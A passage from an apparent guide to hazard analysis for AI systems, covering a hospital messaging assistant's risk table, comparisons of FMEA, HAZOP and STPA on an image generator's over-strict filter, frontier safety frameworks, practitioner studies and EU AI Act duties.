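The team keeps the lock and makes two more changes. First, it stops the assistant from drafting replies to messages that don't need one, such as thanks and repeated questions. A clerk can close these messages, which account for 640 of the 800 daily drafts. That proportion is realistic. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that a New York health system generated drafts for every patient message, although 80% of the messages never received a reply. The remaining 160 drafts take 320 minutes to review, which fits into the nurses' 600 available minutes.

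This change shortens the queue but doesn't make the assistant safer, because the dangerous drafts were all among the 160 that remain. So the team also has the hospital's drug-interaction software check each draft before a nurse sees it. In tests the software blocks 80% of the dangerous drafts, and nurses write those replies themselves, but it also blocks some good drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), which tested automatic error checks on messages of this kind, notes that clinicians have to follow up the false alarms. The hospital's nurses have 280 minutes a day left for this.

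Fewer dangerous drafts now reach the nurses, so the pass mark rises to at most 17 approvals out of 200 planted errors. The team repeats the test using only errors that the software misses, since those are the ones the nurses must catch. The nurses approve 12, or 6%. The new estimate is 576 × 20% × 6% × 1/10 = 0.7 serious harms a year, and the row's rating falls to 1D.

The fifth row takes longer to fill in. The hospital group runs the new queue for four weeks on real messages, with a pharmacist watching for urgent ones. None of the 4,480 messages gets a dangerously late answer. By the rule of three, there could still be as many as 39 late answers a year, and about four serious harms. That puts the row at 1C, so the group can't yet run the queue without the pharmacist. Sixteen weeks without a dangerously late answer would bring it to 1D.

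The group therefore leaves the drafting feature in its supervised trial. Upper management uses the Somali, child and uploaded-file rows to decide whether to launch the rest of the assistant. Until the trial ends, nurses at the other hospitals answer the harder questions without drafts.

### Step 7: Say what would reopen the table

| Event | What the team does |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model | Repeats the Somali, child and planted-error tests, counting from zero |
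| The hospital adds a language | Writes a new row and tests with real questions in that language |
| A patient comes to harm, or nearly does | Checks whether the table has a row for it, then rescores that row and any with the same cause |
| Conversations double to 400,000 a month | Recalculates every yearly figure; the nurse row would rise from 0.7 to 1.4, which is 1C |
| Fewer than four nurses are on duty | Switches off drafting for the day |
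| Engineers change the records server | Repeats the 10,000 forbidden requests |

A new model doesn't affect the server test, because the server refuses forbidden requests whatever the model sends. This is another advantage of putting a mitigation in ordinary software.

The team can't assume that a new model or language will behave like the old one. On *HealMed*'s multiple-choice and logic questions, two open models had almost the same overall accuracy, 65.0% and 65.3%. But one model scored 26.8 points lower in the three languages with the least training text than in the other six, while the other model scored 9.7 points lower. Models scored an average of 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu.

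Switching to a cheaper model could be especially dangerous. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa. They scored each answer from 2 (correct) to −1 (harmful). Five small models that can run on a local computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while one frontier model averaged 2.00 and 1.75. Two of the small models had medical training, which didn't help them in Hausa. The study had only 128 responses, but the gap between the two kinds of model is very large.

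Someone also has to tell the team about the change. The Department of Defense suggests including risk staff in the process that approves changes to a system. That process won't catch an update the vendor makes on its own servers, so the hospital group's contract should require notice and let the group keep the old version until testing is finished. If a new score is higher than the old one, upper management has to accept the risk again.

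### What a second team might write

Another careful team could use the same template and produce a different table. It might decide that 2,400 parents a year are too many to turn away, and therefore include children in the ODD. The assistant would then need each child's weight and a set of children's doses, and the team would have to add several rows. The team might also attribute the nurse hazard to staffing instead of the screen. Reviewing all 800 drafts at two minutes each would take nine more nurses, which would be expensive but would not require changing the assistant's design.

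The second team might give the uploaded file a severity of 1, because a record can reveal a patient's address to a violent former partner. The decision would stay the same, since 1A and 2A are both Unacceptable, and 1D and 2D both go to upper management.

A disagreement about what counts as harm could matter more. In the Hausa study, two raters scored every response separately. They agreed fairly well on whether it was correct (a kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but their kappa was only 0.22 on whether it was harmful. Oladimeji and colleagues traced nearly all of the 22 disagreements to garbled or evasive answers in emergencies. One rater counted these answers as harmful because the patient would not learn to get help, while the other didn't, because they contained no dangerous advice. After the researchers settled on a rule, the share of the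 small models' Hausa answers rated harmful fell from 38% to 25%.

The hospital's Somali test counted only wrong doses. A second team that also counted unintelligible replies to urgent questions would find more failures, and fixing the dose sentences wouldn't remove the additional ones.

The second team might also guess that one dangerous answer in two causes serious harm, rather than one in ten. The estimate in the Somali row after mitigation would then rise from 0.3 serious harms a year to 1.5. The row would then be rated 1C, and the hospital couldn't launch the assistant in Somali. More testing would settle the disagreement, because with 12,000 clean answers instead of 3,000, the estimate would stay below one a year even if every dangerous answer caused serious harm.

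## How do FMEA, HAZOP and STPA differ from the table when applied to AI?

Safety engineers also use other methods to find hazards, which differ from the hazard table mainly in where they start. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts take one part or step at a time and consider how it could go wrong. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they take a parameter of the design, such as the brightness of a picture, and change it using guide words such as "more" or "no". In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start with losses people want to avoid and look for decisions that could cause them. AI Hazard Management, a method from researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, starts with a list of known causes.

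One hazard is enough to compare these methods with the table. A filmmaker sketching a storyboard asks an image generator for "a bride in a nude-colored dress", and the product's filter for sexual content blocks the request. This request is invented, but Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, identified wrongly blocked requests as a hazard when they applied both FMEA and STPA to a generic image generator. They based their analysis on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate such products.

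### FMEA, one step at a time

Engineers have used FMEA since the 1940s. It has six steps:

1. List the functions of each part, or the steps of a process.
2. List the ways each one could go wrong, called failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how often it is likely to occur, from 1 to 10.
5. Identify the controls that would reveal the failure, and score detection from 1 (very likely to catch it) to 10 (very unlikely).
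6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and deal with the highest numbers first.

This is the row for the blocked request, based on one that Rismani and colleagues published. The scores are illustrative.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Filter text prompts |
| Type of failure | Exceeding (the filter does too much) |
| Failure mode | The filter rejects harmless prompts |
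| Effect | Users cannot enter what they want |
| Cause | The filter blocks word combinations that tend to go with harmful content |
| Control | The product team monitors user feedback |
| Risk priority number | Severity 4 × occurrence 6 × detection 7 = 168 |

The detection score, which the hazard risk index (HRI) lacks, is useful here because blocked filmmakers may give up without complaining, so the team could miss most of the problem. But it also makes the risk priority number easy to lower. If the team began reading a sample of blocked prompts every week, the detection score might improve from 7 to 3. That would reduce the risk priority number from 168 to 72, even though the filter would still block just as many harmless requests. Multiplying the scores also has the same problem as multiplying HRI categories.

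### FMEA in ethics audits

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, made FMEA part of an audit that a company's own staff carry out before launch. They widened the meaning of failure to include breaking one of the company's stated principles, such as privacy or non-discrimination. The auditors start the FMEA from documents and interviews before testing anything, use it to decide what to test first, and update it with the results.

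One imaginary client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. The early analysis identifies people the detector may overlook, including some autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. After testing, the client might retrain the detector on more varied faces or let customers choose whether to use it. Another client wants software to screen for child abuse, where a missed case could leave a child dead and a false alarm could break up a family. The auditors might recommend canceling that project.

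The audit ranks each risk as high, mid or low by combining its likelihood and severity, with no score for detection. The likelihood comes from how often failures occur when auditors deliberately try to provoke them, so it is a poor guide to how often they occur in ordinary use.

In 2022, Li and Chignell published FMEA-AI, a version of FMEA for assessing fairness. Rismani and colleagues cite it as an account of how FMEA could reveal fairness failures.

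### Does FMEA work only for parts that wear out?

Khlaaf cites the audit by Raji and colleagues as an example of borrowing the wrong method. In her view, FMEA suits the random failures of hardware, not the systematic failures of software and machine-learning models. She also objects that FMEA examines parts separately and so misses failures that emerge from the whole system. She suspects that the term "software FMEA" has misled people, since it usually refers to FMEA of programmable controllers and chips, which are much closer to hardware than what AI developers call software.

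Engineers also use FMEA on processes, where each row is a step that people or software carry out. Rismani and colleagues applied it to six steps for filtering training data, taken from the public documentation of Parti, a Google image model, and found 22 failure modes. The published causes include a wrong filter threshold and the lack of any requirement to filter sensitive data. These are design mistakes and human decisions, which can cause harm without any part wearing out.

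One of the 22 was a filter for non-English text that also removes English words that are new or used only by certain social groups. The model might then not respond correctly to words used by artists from those groups. This failure is systematic because the filter would make the same mistake with every such word. Rismani and colleagues found it without changing the standard method.

Khlaaf's objection to FMEA is too broad. She is right that nobody can look up a failure rate for a badly chosen threshold, which makes the occurrence score doubtful, but the probability letter in her own template has the same weakness. Her point about emergent failures is stronger, because an analyst working through an FMEA row by row can easily miss a problem that needs two rows to explain.

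### HAZOP and its guide words

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. A team takes a parameter, such as the flow through a pipe, and combines it with each guide word to get "no flow", "more flow" or "reverse flow". For each deviation that could really happen, the team records the causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any action needed.

In 2015 Zendel and colleagues adapted the method to computer vision as CV-HAZOP, to help developers check whether their test images cover the situations that could defeat a vision program. Khlaaf cites it as one of the few attempts to bring general methods from system or software safety into AI. The mole-checking app from earlier sections shows how guide words can produce test images:

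| Parameter | Guide word | Deviation to test |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of light | More | Glare from the flash hides the edge of the mole |
| Amount of light | Less | The photograph is too dark to show its color |
| Color of light | Other than | A yellow lamp changes the color of the skin |
| Mole in the frame | Part of | The picture cuts off half the mole |
| Mole in the frame | As well as | A tattoo or a second mole appears beside it |

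An analyst using HAZOP can find the yellow light that they would miss with Khlaaf's context fields, because HAZOP requires them to consider what else the light could be. Each HAZOP row also describes a photograph that someone can take to test the system, whereas the analyst would need to think hard about how to turn a field like "race" or "end user" into a test.

HAZOP shares the weakness that Ryan and McDermid see in written ODDs, because people choose the parameters in human terms. Its guide words are also hard to apply to language, since it isn't clear what "more" of a sentence's meaning would be. But they do work on the filter, where "more" strictness means blocking harmless prompts, and "part of" the prompt suggests a filter that reacts to "nude" and ignores "-colored dress".

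### STPA, from losses to decisions

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA for AI as Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). Its image-generator case follows the four standard steps.

**Losses and hazards.** Analysts ask the people concerned what they value, then list what those people could lose. For the image generator, the list was creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. Analysts then list the hazards that could lead to those losses. The image generator had three hazards, one of which was that the system cannot generate an image. That hazard could lead to every listed loss except quality.

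The analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part. Downward arrows show control actions, such as setting a filter's threshold, and upward arrows show feedback. Here a responsible-AI team and a product team are at the top, with the prompt filter, the image model and the image filter below them.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts go through the control actions and consider four ways each could be unsafe. The controller might not take the action, take it when it does harm, take it too early or too late, or stop too soon or continue too long. This step produced 16 unsafe actions, including these two:

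| Controller | Controls | Action | Why it is unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible-AI team | Prompt filter | Design new filters | Done badly: the filters block most prompts that users want | No image |
| Responsible-AI team | Prompt filter | Design new filters | Too late: the filters are not ready at launch | Unsafe image |

Guarding against the problem in either row can make the other more likely. For example, a team that rushes out a strict filter to avoid the second problem may well cause the first.

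Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why someone would take the unsafe action. In one scenario, the responsible-AI team has no time to choose a new threshold, so the product launches with an old one, possibly set for a different use. In another, the product team never sees the filters' results, so it can't tell that the filters are blocking the wrong things.

### When every part passes its test

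STPA is most useful when a product causes harm even though each of its parts works as intended. The image generator that Rismani and colleagues analyzed makes 16 images for each prompt and then checks them with a filter. Suppose the team that built the filter had to keep false alarms to 1% of harmless images, and it succeeded. The product team, wanting to be careful, decides to reject the whole request if the filter flags any of the 16. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless requests that the product rejects is

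1 − 0.99¹⁶ = 14.9%

The true figure would probably be lower, since images from the same prompt resemble each other and the filter may misjudge all of them in the same way. It could still be many times the 1% that the filter's team measured. Both teams made reasonable decisions, and the problem comes from combining them.

An analyst could record this in a hazard table, but nothing in the table would prompt the idea. The table's context categories lead analysts to combine training data with race, for example, but not one component's output with the next component. A control diagram shows the filter's output feeding into a decision about the whole request, which gives an analyst a reason to ask how one affects the other.

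Rismani, Dobbe and Moon give the example of a model that researchers in the Netherlands are developing to warn doctors of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. An audit of the model alone could find its accuracy and fairness acceptable, yet a baby might still die because a doctor trusted or misread an imperfect warning. STPA can include this hazard because it treats the doctor as part of the system.

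STPA might also have helped the hospital group in the previous section. Its team discovered that urgent questions would wait too long only after locking the "Approve" button. The third step of STPA includes "Nurse approves the draft too late" as a standard possibility, so an analyst would have considered it before anyone changed the button.

### What PHASE changed

PHASE keeps the steps of STPA but changes how analysts interpret them. Losses include poor performance and social harms, such as lost privacy or justice, as well as death and damage. Analysts draw the system boundary around the work of developing or using the model, because developers can control their data and design choices but not exactly what the model learns.

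The diagram also has to allow for parts that change roles. If doctors may ignore the sepsis warning, they are in control and the warning is feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning system controls the doctors, and the unsafe actions are different even though the software is the same.

Conventional STPA usually deals with systems whose abilities are fixed. PHASE adds a kind of loss scenario for systems whose abilities change. In this scenario, a developer may retrain a model, or people may start using it for new purposes, while the safeguards stay the same.

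PHASE assigns no probability or priority to unsafe actions, so a team that finds 16 still has to decide which to fix first. It also doesn't explain how to write the safety requirements, which Khlaaf's template includes under mitigations. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' choices, and that "control" and "feedback" poorly describe some human relationships, such as making a decision together.

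The direct comparison with FMEA partly supports STPA's reputation for finding interactions. In the study of data preparation, both methods found the filter that removes new English words. STPA also found that the responsible-AI team might deliver its requirements too late for the product team to use them. The evidence is modest because the same person led both analyses and could have carried ideas from one to the other, and because the FMEA covered only the filtering steps, so it had no row for the handover between teams.

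### A ready-made list of causes

Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, save analysts from starting with a blank page. They collected 24 "AI hazards" from the literature, using the term for root causes rather than the dangerous conditions themselves. Most would go under hazard source or hazard description in Khlaaf's template. These are some of the entries, beginning with the first on the list:

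| Cause | Stage of the life cycle | Type | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the ODD | Scoping; data preparation; deployment; monitoring | Procedural | Application |
| Discriminative data bias | Data preparation | Socio-technical | System |
| Incorrect data labels | Data preparation | Technical | System |
| Poor model design choices | Scoping; modeling | Procedural | System |
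| Data drift (new inputs stop resembling the training data) | Monitoring | Technical | System |

The type of cause indicates how to check for it. Developers can measure a technical cause and set a limit for it. A socio-technical cause also needs human judgment about which measure to use. For a procedural cause, one person writes down the reasons for a decision and another reviews them. The level suggests who should act: mainly the developers if the problem is in the AI software, or a wider group that includes experts in the field if it concerns the whole application.

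At each stage of development, the team selects the causes that can arise, removes any that don't apply and records why. It sets acceptance limits for the rest, tests them, applies mitigations and tests again. It also has to check for side effects, since making a model more robust can make it less accurate.

Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate this with a neural network for detecting electrical faults that can start wildfires. They ruled out discriminative bias because the data consisted only of voltage and current readings. That may have been hasty, because if most of the readings came from newer power lines in wealthy areas, the network could miss more faults in poor ones. An analyst using Khlaaf's template would at least have had to consider social class.

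The case study was a simulation based on four hours of interviews with the project's lead data scientist and domain expert. It explains the process but reports no test results, so it does not show that the process made the network safer. The list of 24 causes is also narrow. It mainly concerns deep neural networks, 19 of the causes are at the level of the AI software, and it has no entry for prompt injection.

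### One blocked request, five entries

| Method | Entry for the nude-colored dress | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard table | Arts and culture; end user; the filter blocks harmless requests; 4B | Limit the share of harmless requests that the filter may block, and test it |
| FMEA | The prompt filter does too much; 4 × 6 × 7 = 168 | Read a sample of blocked prompts |
| HAZOP | "Part of": the filter reacts to one word and ignores the rest | Add prompts with harmless uses of risky words to the test set |
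| STPA | The responsible-AI team supplies a filter that blocks wanted prompts, and the product team gets no feedback | Report blocked requests to the product team; review the threshold for every product |
| AI Hazard Management | Insufficient data representation: the filter's training data has few harmless uses of "nude" | Add examples and retrain the filter |

A team could sensibly take all five next steps, but the choice of method affects which explanation it finds first. FMEA and HAZOP both lead to the filter's behavior, the list of causes leads to its training data, and STPA leads to the relationship between the teams.

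The methods also differ in how much weight they give the blocked request. A missing picture would normally have a severity of 4 in the hazard table, so even if it happened constantly, it would be rated 4A, which ordinary management can accept under the Codex rules. The table would give more weight to a filter that mostly blocked one group's requests, but only if an analyst judged that the discrimination could cause mental or physical harm. In the STPA, by contrast, creativity and accessibility were listed as losses from the beginning.

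### Choosing and combining methods

FMEA suits a workflow that the people doing it can describe step by step, such as preparing a dataset. HAZOP works well when inputs vary in ways that people can name and the team needs ideas for tests. STPA is best for a product that combines several models, teams or human decisions. The list of causes suits developers who train their own models. It would have been less useful to the hospital group, which bought its model and couldn't inspect the training data.

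The hazard table is better than FMEA, HAZOP or STPA for tracking results, because it puts the harm, the score and the mitigation in one place. But Khlaaf considers it necessary to use additional methods, such as STPA or safety cases, for emergent behavior, and recommends documenting where data came from and how decisions relate to requirements.

A reasonable order is to start with STPA, while the team can still change who controls what. Rismani and colleagues recommend doing it before FMEA because individual steps are usually easier to change later than who controls what. The team can then use FMEA or HAZOP on the steps and inputs that look most dangerous, and check the list of causes at each stage of development.

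Most of the findings fit into Khlaaf's template. An unsafe control action can go under trigger event, the loss scenario under hazard source and description, and the loss under potential effects. Rows that come from the same interaction should list each other's IDs, or the table will split up the problem that STPA revealed. The team also has to score each hazard again, because a risk priority number of 168 has no equivalent HRI.

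The lead analyst in the image-generator study spent 10 to 12 hours on each method for each of three parts of the product, or 60 to 72 hours in total, and the results were only illustrative. A small company might do better to run STPA on the part of its product that could do the most harm and use the list of 24 causes as a quick check on the rest.

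## Who uses hazard tables on AI systems, and what have they found?

Hazard tables are routine in the car industry, including for cars that contain AI, but few AI developers in other industries have published one. Khlaaf's template has been public since 2023, but no organization seems to have published a table made with it. Some organizations may use it privately, since companies have little reason to publish a list of the ways their products could hurt people.

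There is even less evidence about results. AI practitioners have told researchers that they would welcome more structure, and researchers who tried related methods found plausible hazards. But nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment testing whether people find more hazards with a table than without one.

### Cars and other vehicles

A carmaker that follows ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, has to carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Each row of the table combines a malfunction with a driving situation and gets three ratings. Severity is how bad the injuries could be. Exposure is how often cars are in that situation. Controllability is how easily the driver, or someone else on the road, could prevent the accident. Together the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the most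 demanding. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a lane-keeping system suddenly steers toward oncoming traffic. The crash could kill people, drivers use two-way roads almost every day, and the driver has little time to react. All three ratings are the worst possible, so the hazard gets a D. If most drivers could correct the steering in time, the controllability rating would improve by one step and the level would fall to C.

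None of the three ratings is a failure rate for the software, so engineers don't have to guess one. As with the military's software grid, the level determines how carefully they must build and check the system.

HARA has two weaknesses when the system contains AI. First, a driverless car has no driver to correct the steering, so controllability does little to distinguish hazards. Second, ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, but a vision system that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow may be working as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of that kind.

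The US Department of Transportation has described hazard tables for AI without requiring anyone to use them. Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024), in *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, a white paper produced with a NASA safety project, explain that HARA, STPA and similar methods all lead to a table of causes, hazards and harms. These are three of their sample rows, slightly shortened:

| Function | Hazard | Potential harms |
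|---|---|---|
| Detecting and avoiding objects | Avoiding objects that don't exist; hitting objects the system hasn't seen | Crash, stop of service, wrong route |
| Handing control between car and driver | An unwanted handover, or none when the driver needs one | The driver can't control the vehicle; crash |
| Traffic signals | Failure to recognize vehicles | Signals stop vehicles for no reason or send them into occupied space |

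The sample has no column for causes, although the text calls for one, so an engineer couldn't tell from the last row whether to clean a camera or collect more pictures of trucks. The rows also have no scores. The white paper is meant as a starting point and doesn't report what any manufacturer found by filling in such a table.

Yu and colleagues disagree with Khlaaf about whether it makes sense to measure a failure rate for machine learning. Khlaaf treats all software failures as systematic, which would make measuring a failure rate senseless. Yu and colleagues accept that aviation engineers consider the failure rates of ordinary software impossible to quantify, but argue that machine learning is different because its performance is statistical. Both views can be right, because a model may get the same picture wrong every time, which is a systematic failure, while testers can still estimate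 the share of pictures it gets wrong. The estimate is least reliable for situations that nobody thought to include in the training or test data, and Yu and colleagues expect many of the hazards to come from those situations.

They also recommend assessing the system's total risk as well as each hazard. Suppose a table has 200 independent hazards, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 over a vehicle's life. Every row gets a D (Remote) on the military scale. The chance that at least one of them causes an accident is

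1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ = 2.0%

which would be a B (Probable). A manager who read the table row by row would see no hazard above D.

### What frontier developers publish

The three Codex rows from 2022 are still the clearest public example of a hazard table from a frontier AI developer. Stelling and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of 12 companies and found that none had published severity and probability scores for its risk models, which are its accounts of how AI could lead to a disaster. The frameworks' overall scores in the review ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

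Several companies publish parts of a hazard row. Meta lists catastrophic outcomes, each with a scenario and the capabilities that would make it possible. One outcome is the fully automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and one enabling capability is solving hacking challenges at a professional level. In Khlaaf's template, the outcome would go under "potential effects" and the scenario under "trigger event". Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, but not for specific scenarios. The reviewers could not connect NVIDIA's 1-to-64 score to any risk scenarios.

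The reviewers' most worrying finding is that the companies scored between 0 and 10% for processes to identify new kinds of risk. Most frameworks cover two to four areas chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and set thresholds for each. These thresholds help a company notice when a model has become dangerous in a way it expected. A hazard analysis is also supposed to uncover dangers the company didn't expect, and the frameworks contain little that would do this.

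Besides covering only written commitments, the review is a snapshot. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the policy that the reviewers had scored.

### Hazard logs in system cards

In a system card, a developer explains what an AI system does, how they tested it and what its known limits are. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their main models, and Meta has published 22 for the systems behind Facebook and Instagram. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) at the software company Red Hat complain that these cards leave out the safety problems that developers have fixed, and propose adding a hazard log.

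Each hazard in the log would have an identifier, a probability score and a description of the safeguards against it. The log would leave out severity, because the harm depends on how a customer uses the system. A hospital and a toy shop could therefore start from the same log and add their own severity scores. This would suit Khlaaf's template, in which each use needs its own assessment.

The authors illustrate the log with an invented health chatbot. Users discover they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The safety team records the hazard as ASH-2025-0142, makes a filter more sensitive to celebrity names, and instructs the chatbot to refer such questions to a medical professional. The team then publishes version 1.3 of the card.

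A clinic that used this chatbot could see what had gone wrong and which version contained the fix, but not how well the fix worked, because the sample entry gives no failure rate from before or after the change. Khlaaf's template has the same gap, since it has no field for verification.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues admit that keeping a card up to date takes a lot of work, so they propose that software fill in most of it whenever developers build a new version. The software could also block a release if a hazard had no mitigation status. Automation is good for copying version numbers and test results, but the release check only confirms that someone has filled in the field. A team in a hurry could write "mitigated" and release the product without mitigating the hazard.

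Developers would assign their own hazard numbers until a central body took over, which the authors concede could produce overlapping and confusing entries. The authors don't report that any developer has adopted the log.

### What practitioners say

For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic interviewed four people from industry, three consultants and a university instructor for half an hour each. All eight thought it was important to consider hazards, but only one described a formal process that tracked them. Formal methods were mostly confined to regulated industries such as aerospace and finance.

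Teams generally recorded hazards in spreadsheets, which made it hard to connect an entry to a stage of the system's development. One company knew about specialist software but wouldn't pay for it. Another company liked a new hazard-analysis method that a participant had developed, but found it too complicated for its schedule. The instructor taught students to analyze faults but saw no sign that they used the technique in later work.

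Some obstacles came from the organizations more than from the tools. One team left its designer out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title", although a designer may know best how users will misread a screen. Some organizations avoided looking for hazards because a written record could show that they had known about a danger.

One company paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later happened. This rewards foresight, but an employee whose warning led to a fix would apparently get nothing. Paying for reports that lead to a design change would be better.

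Eight people are too few to show how common any of this is. The researchers approached 37, and two of the eight who took part asked to see the questions in advance to make sure they could discuss the subject, so the companies most worried about liability are probably missing from the sample.

In a larger study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies about safety engineering. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing FMEA, using a car tire as the example, and another five introducing STPA, using a surgical technique. Participants then discussed each method for about ten minutes and considered how they would apply it to a system they had assessed before.

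They liked the structure. Their existing practices included brainstorming, reading about similar products, and tests designed from scratch for each project, and they had no common definition of risk. One product manager said that sociologists tend to think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure. A hazard table could help because it has separate fields for system failures and harm to people.

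Participants' doubts were mostly about the companies. Product teams are rewarded for launching products, and a safety review can delay a launch. Where reviews were voluntary, some teams skipped them. Another product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might need to hire a new type of person. Participants were interested in STPA only if they could see concrete evidence that it worked.

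They also identified three problems that apply to hazard tables. First, they were good at naming failures but unsure whether their lists were complete. Second, they often had no basis for estimating a probability, and one research scientist said a harm might be 10% or 90% likely. Third, they questioned how the methods would work for a model with many uses or no particular use. Khlaaf's requirement to choose an application first addresses the third problem, but her template does much less for the other two.

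The study's 30 participants had no background in safety engineering and were giving first impressions. Only two were engineers, and most came from large multinational companies. The study is good evidence about what would stop companies from adopting these methods, but it can't show whether the methods find hazards.

### What researchers found when they tried the methods

Rismani and colleagues came closer to a test in their image-generator study. They applied FMEA and STPA to three parts of the same product and counted what each method found.

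| Part of the product | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with its filters | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals don't show that the methods are equally good. The researchers narrowed each analysis to save time. For example, the FMEA covered only three of the seven steps in the filmmaker's work, and the STPA of the training data covered four of six control actions. A failure mode and an unsafe control action are also different things, so the counts can't be compared directly. The researchers also didn't include a third analysis by someone working without a method.

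The more useful result is that 12 of the first 22 failure modes had clear social or ethical implications, even though the researchers used standard FMEA. They compared their findings with published work and concluded that some were new, including the filter that removes recently coined English words. They didn't test whether any of the failures happened in a real product, and they note that validation is difficult because the analysis predicts failures that haven't occurred. They also think developers and experienced safety engineers, who took no part in the analysis, would have improved it.

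Rismani and colleagues later tried STPA on three systems while developing PHASE: the sepsis warning for premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the image generator. The insulin algorithm acts without a person approving each dose. The losses listed for it include loss of comfort and autonomy as well as injury and death, so a treatment can count as harmful even if it keeps the patient alive.

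The unsafe actions in the three cases fell into three groups: malfunctions, bad decisions or misuse, and failures of coordination. A common cause was a lack of feedback between teams. For example, developers often train a model on data that another group collected earlier and have no routine way to tell that group about problems.

According to the study, PHASE makes harm traceable. In its hypothetical example, a doctor misdiagnoses a baby after a sepsis warning. The control diagram would help investigators work out whether the problem began with the data, the model or the doctor's understanding of the warning, and who could have prevented it. This is plausible, and more specific than blaming "the AI", but the study doesn't report that any of the three teams changed its system because of the analysis.

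The two analyses also used different amounts of information. The lead author met two researchers every month for eight months to discuss the insulin system, but relied mainly on one meeting and a published paper for the sepsis warning. Differences between the analyses could therefore reflect how much the author knew about each system.

### How many hazards did everyone miss?

A proper experiment would have teams analyze the same product in the same amount of time, some with a hazard table and others with a blank page. The results would be hard to score because nobody has a complete list of the product's hazards.

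Comparing two teams gives a rough way around this. The authors of PHASE already recommend using several analysts and checking their lists against each other. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, a second finds 25, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it may have found about half of all the hazards there are:

20 × 25 / 10 = 50

Together the teams found 35 different hazards, so about 15 are still missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Still, an overlap of two hazards instead of 10 would be a clear warning that neither list was close to complete.

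No published study seems to have measured this kind of agreement between teams using an AI hazard table.

### What the law requires

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk-management process for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of its duties correspond to a field in Khlaaf's template, though the article doesn't require a table.

| Duty under Article 9 | Where it would go in the template |
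|---|---|
| Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Hazard description, protected characteristics, potential effects |
| Evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse | Application, users, hazard risk index (HRI) |
| Adopt measures against the risks | Recommended mitigations |
| Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | HRI after mitigation, but the template has no rule for what is acceptable |
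| Test against measures and thresholds set in advance | No field |
| Evaluate risks that emerge after release | No field |

A company that filled in the template perfectly would therefore still have duties left to meet. The fourteenth field suggested earlier, for the test and its pass mark, would cover the fifth duty. A list of events that reopen the table, like the hospital's, would help with the sixth.

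An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The details are meant to come from a European risk-management standard, prEN 18228, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC took on. Once the European Commission has listed such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it can be presumed to meet the duties the standard covers.

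Frontier developers have separate obligations. In the EU, they can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the EU AI Office a safety framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and they can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

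Companies have an incentive to keep their commitments vague. It is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to keep risks "acceptable". A hazard table with pass marks would be much easier to enforce, so a cautious lawyer might advise against including one. Regulators could remove this incentive by requiring every company to state its pass marks.

### Paperwork or a useful record?

Critics say hazard analysis easily becomes paperwork, and there is some evidence for this. A consultant told Martelaro and colleagues that some organizations do it mainly to placate newer staff. Another participant complained that the work is never finished, because the system has changed by the time the team completes its review. Martelaro and colleagues also cite safety researchers who doubt that some formal methods are useful and think companies use them mostly because regulators require it.

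A completed table can do harm if it falsely reassures people, as the official risk assessment did for the naval vessel in Leveson's example.

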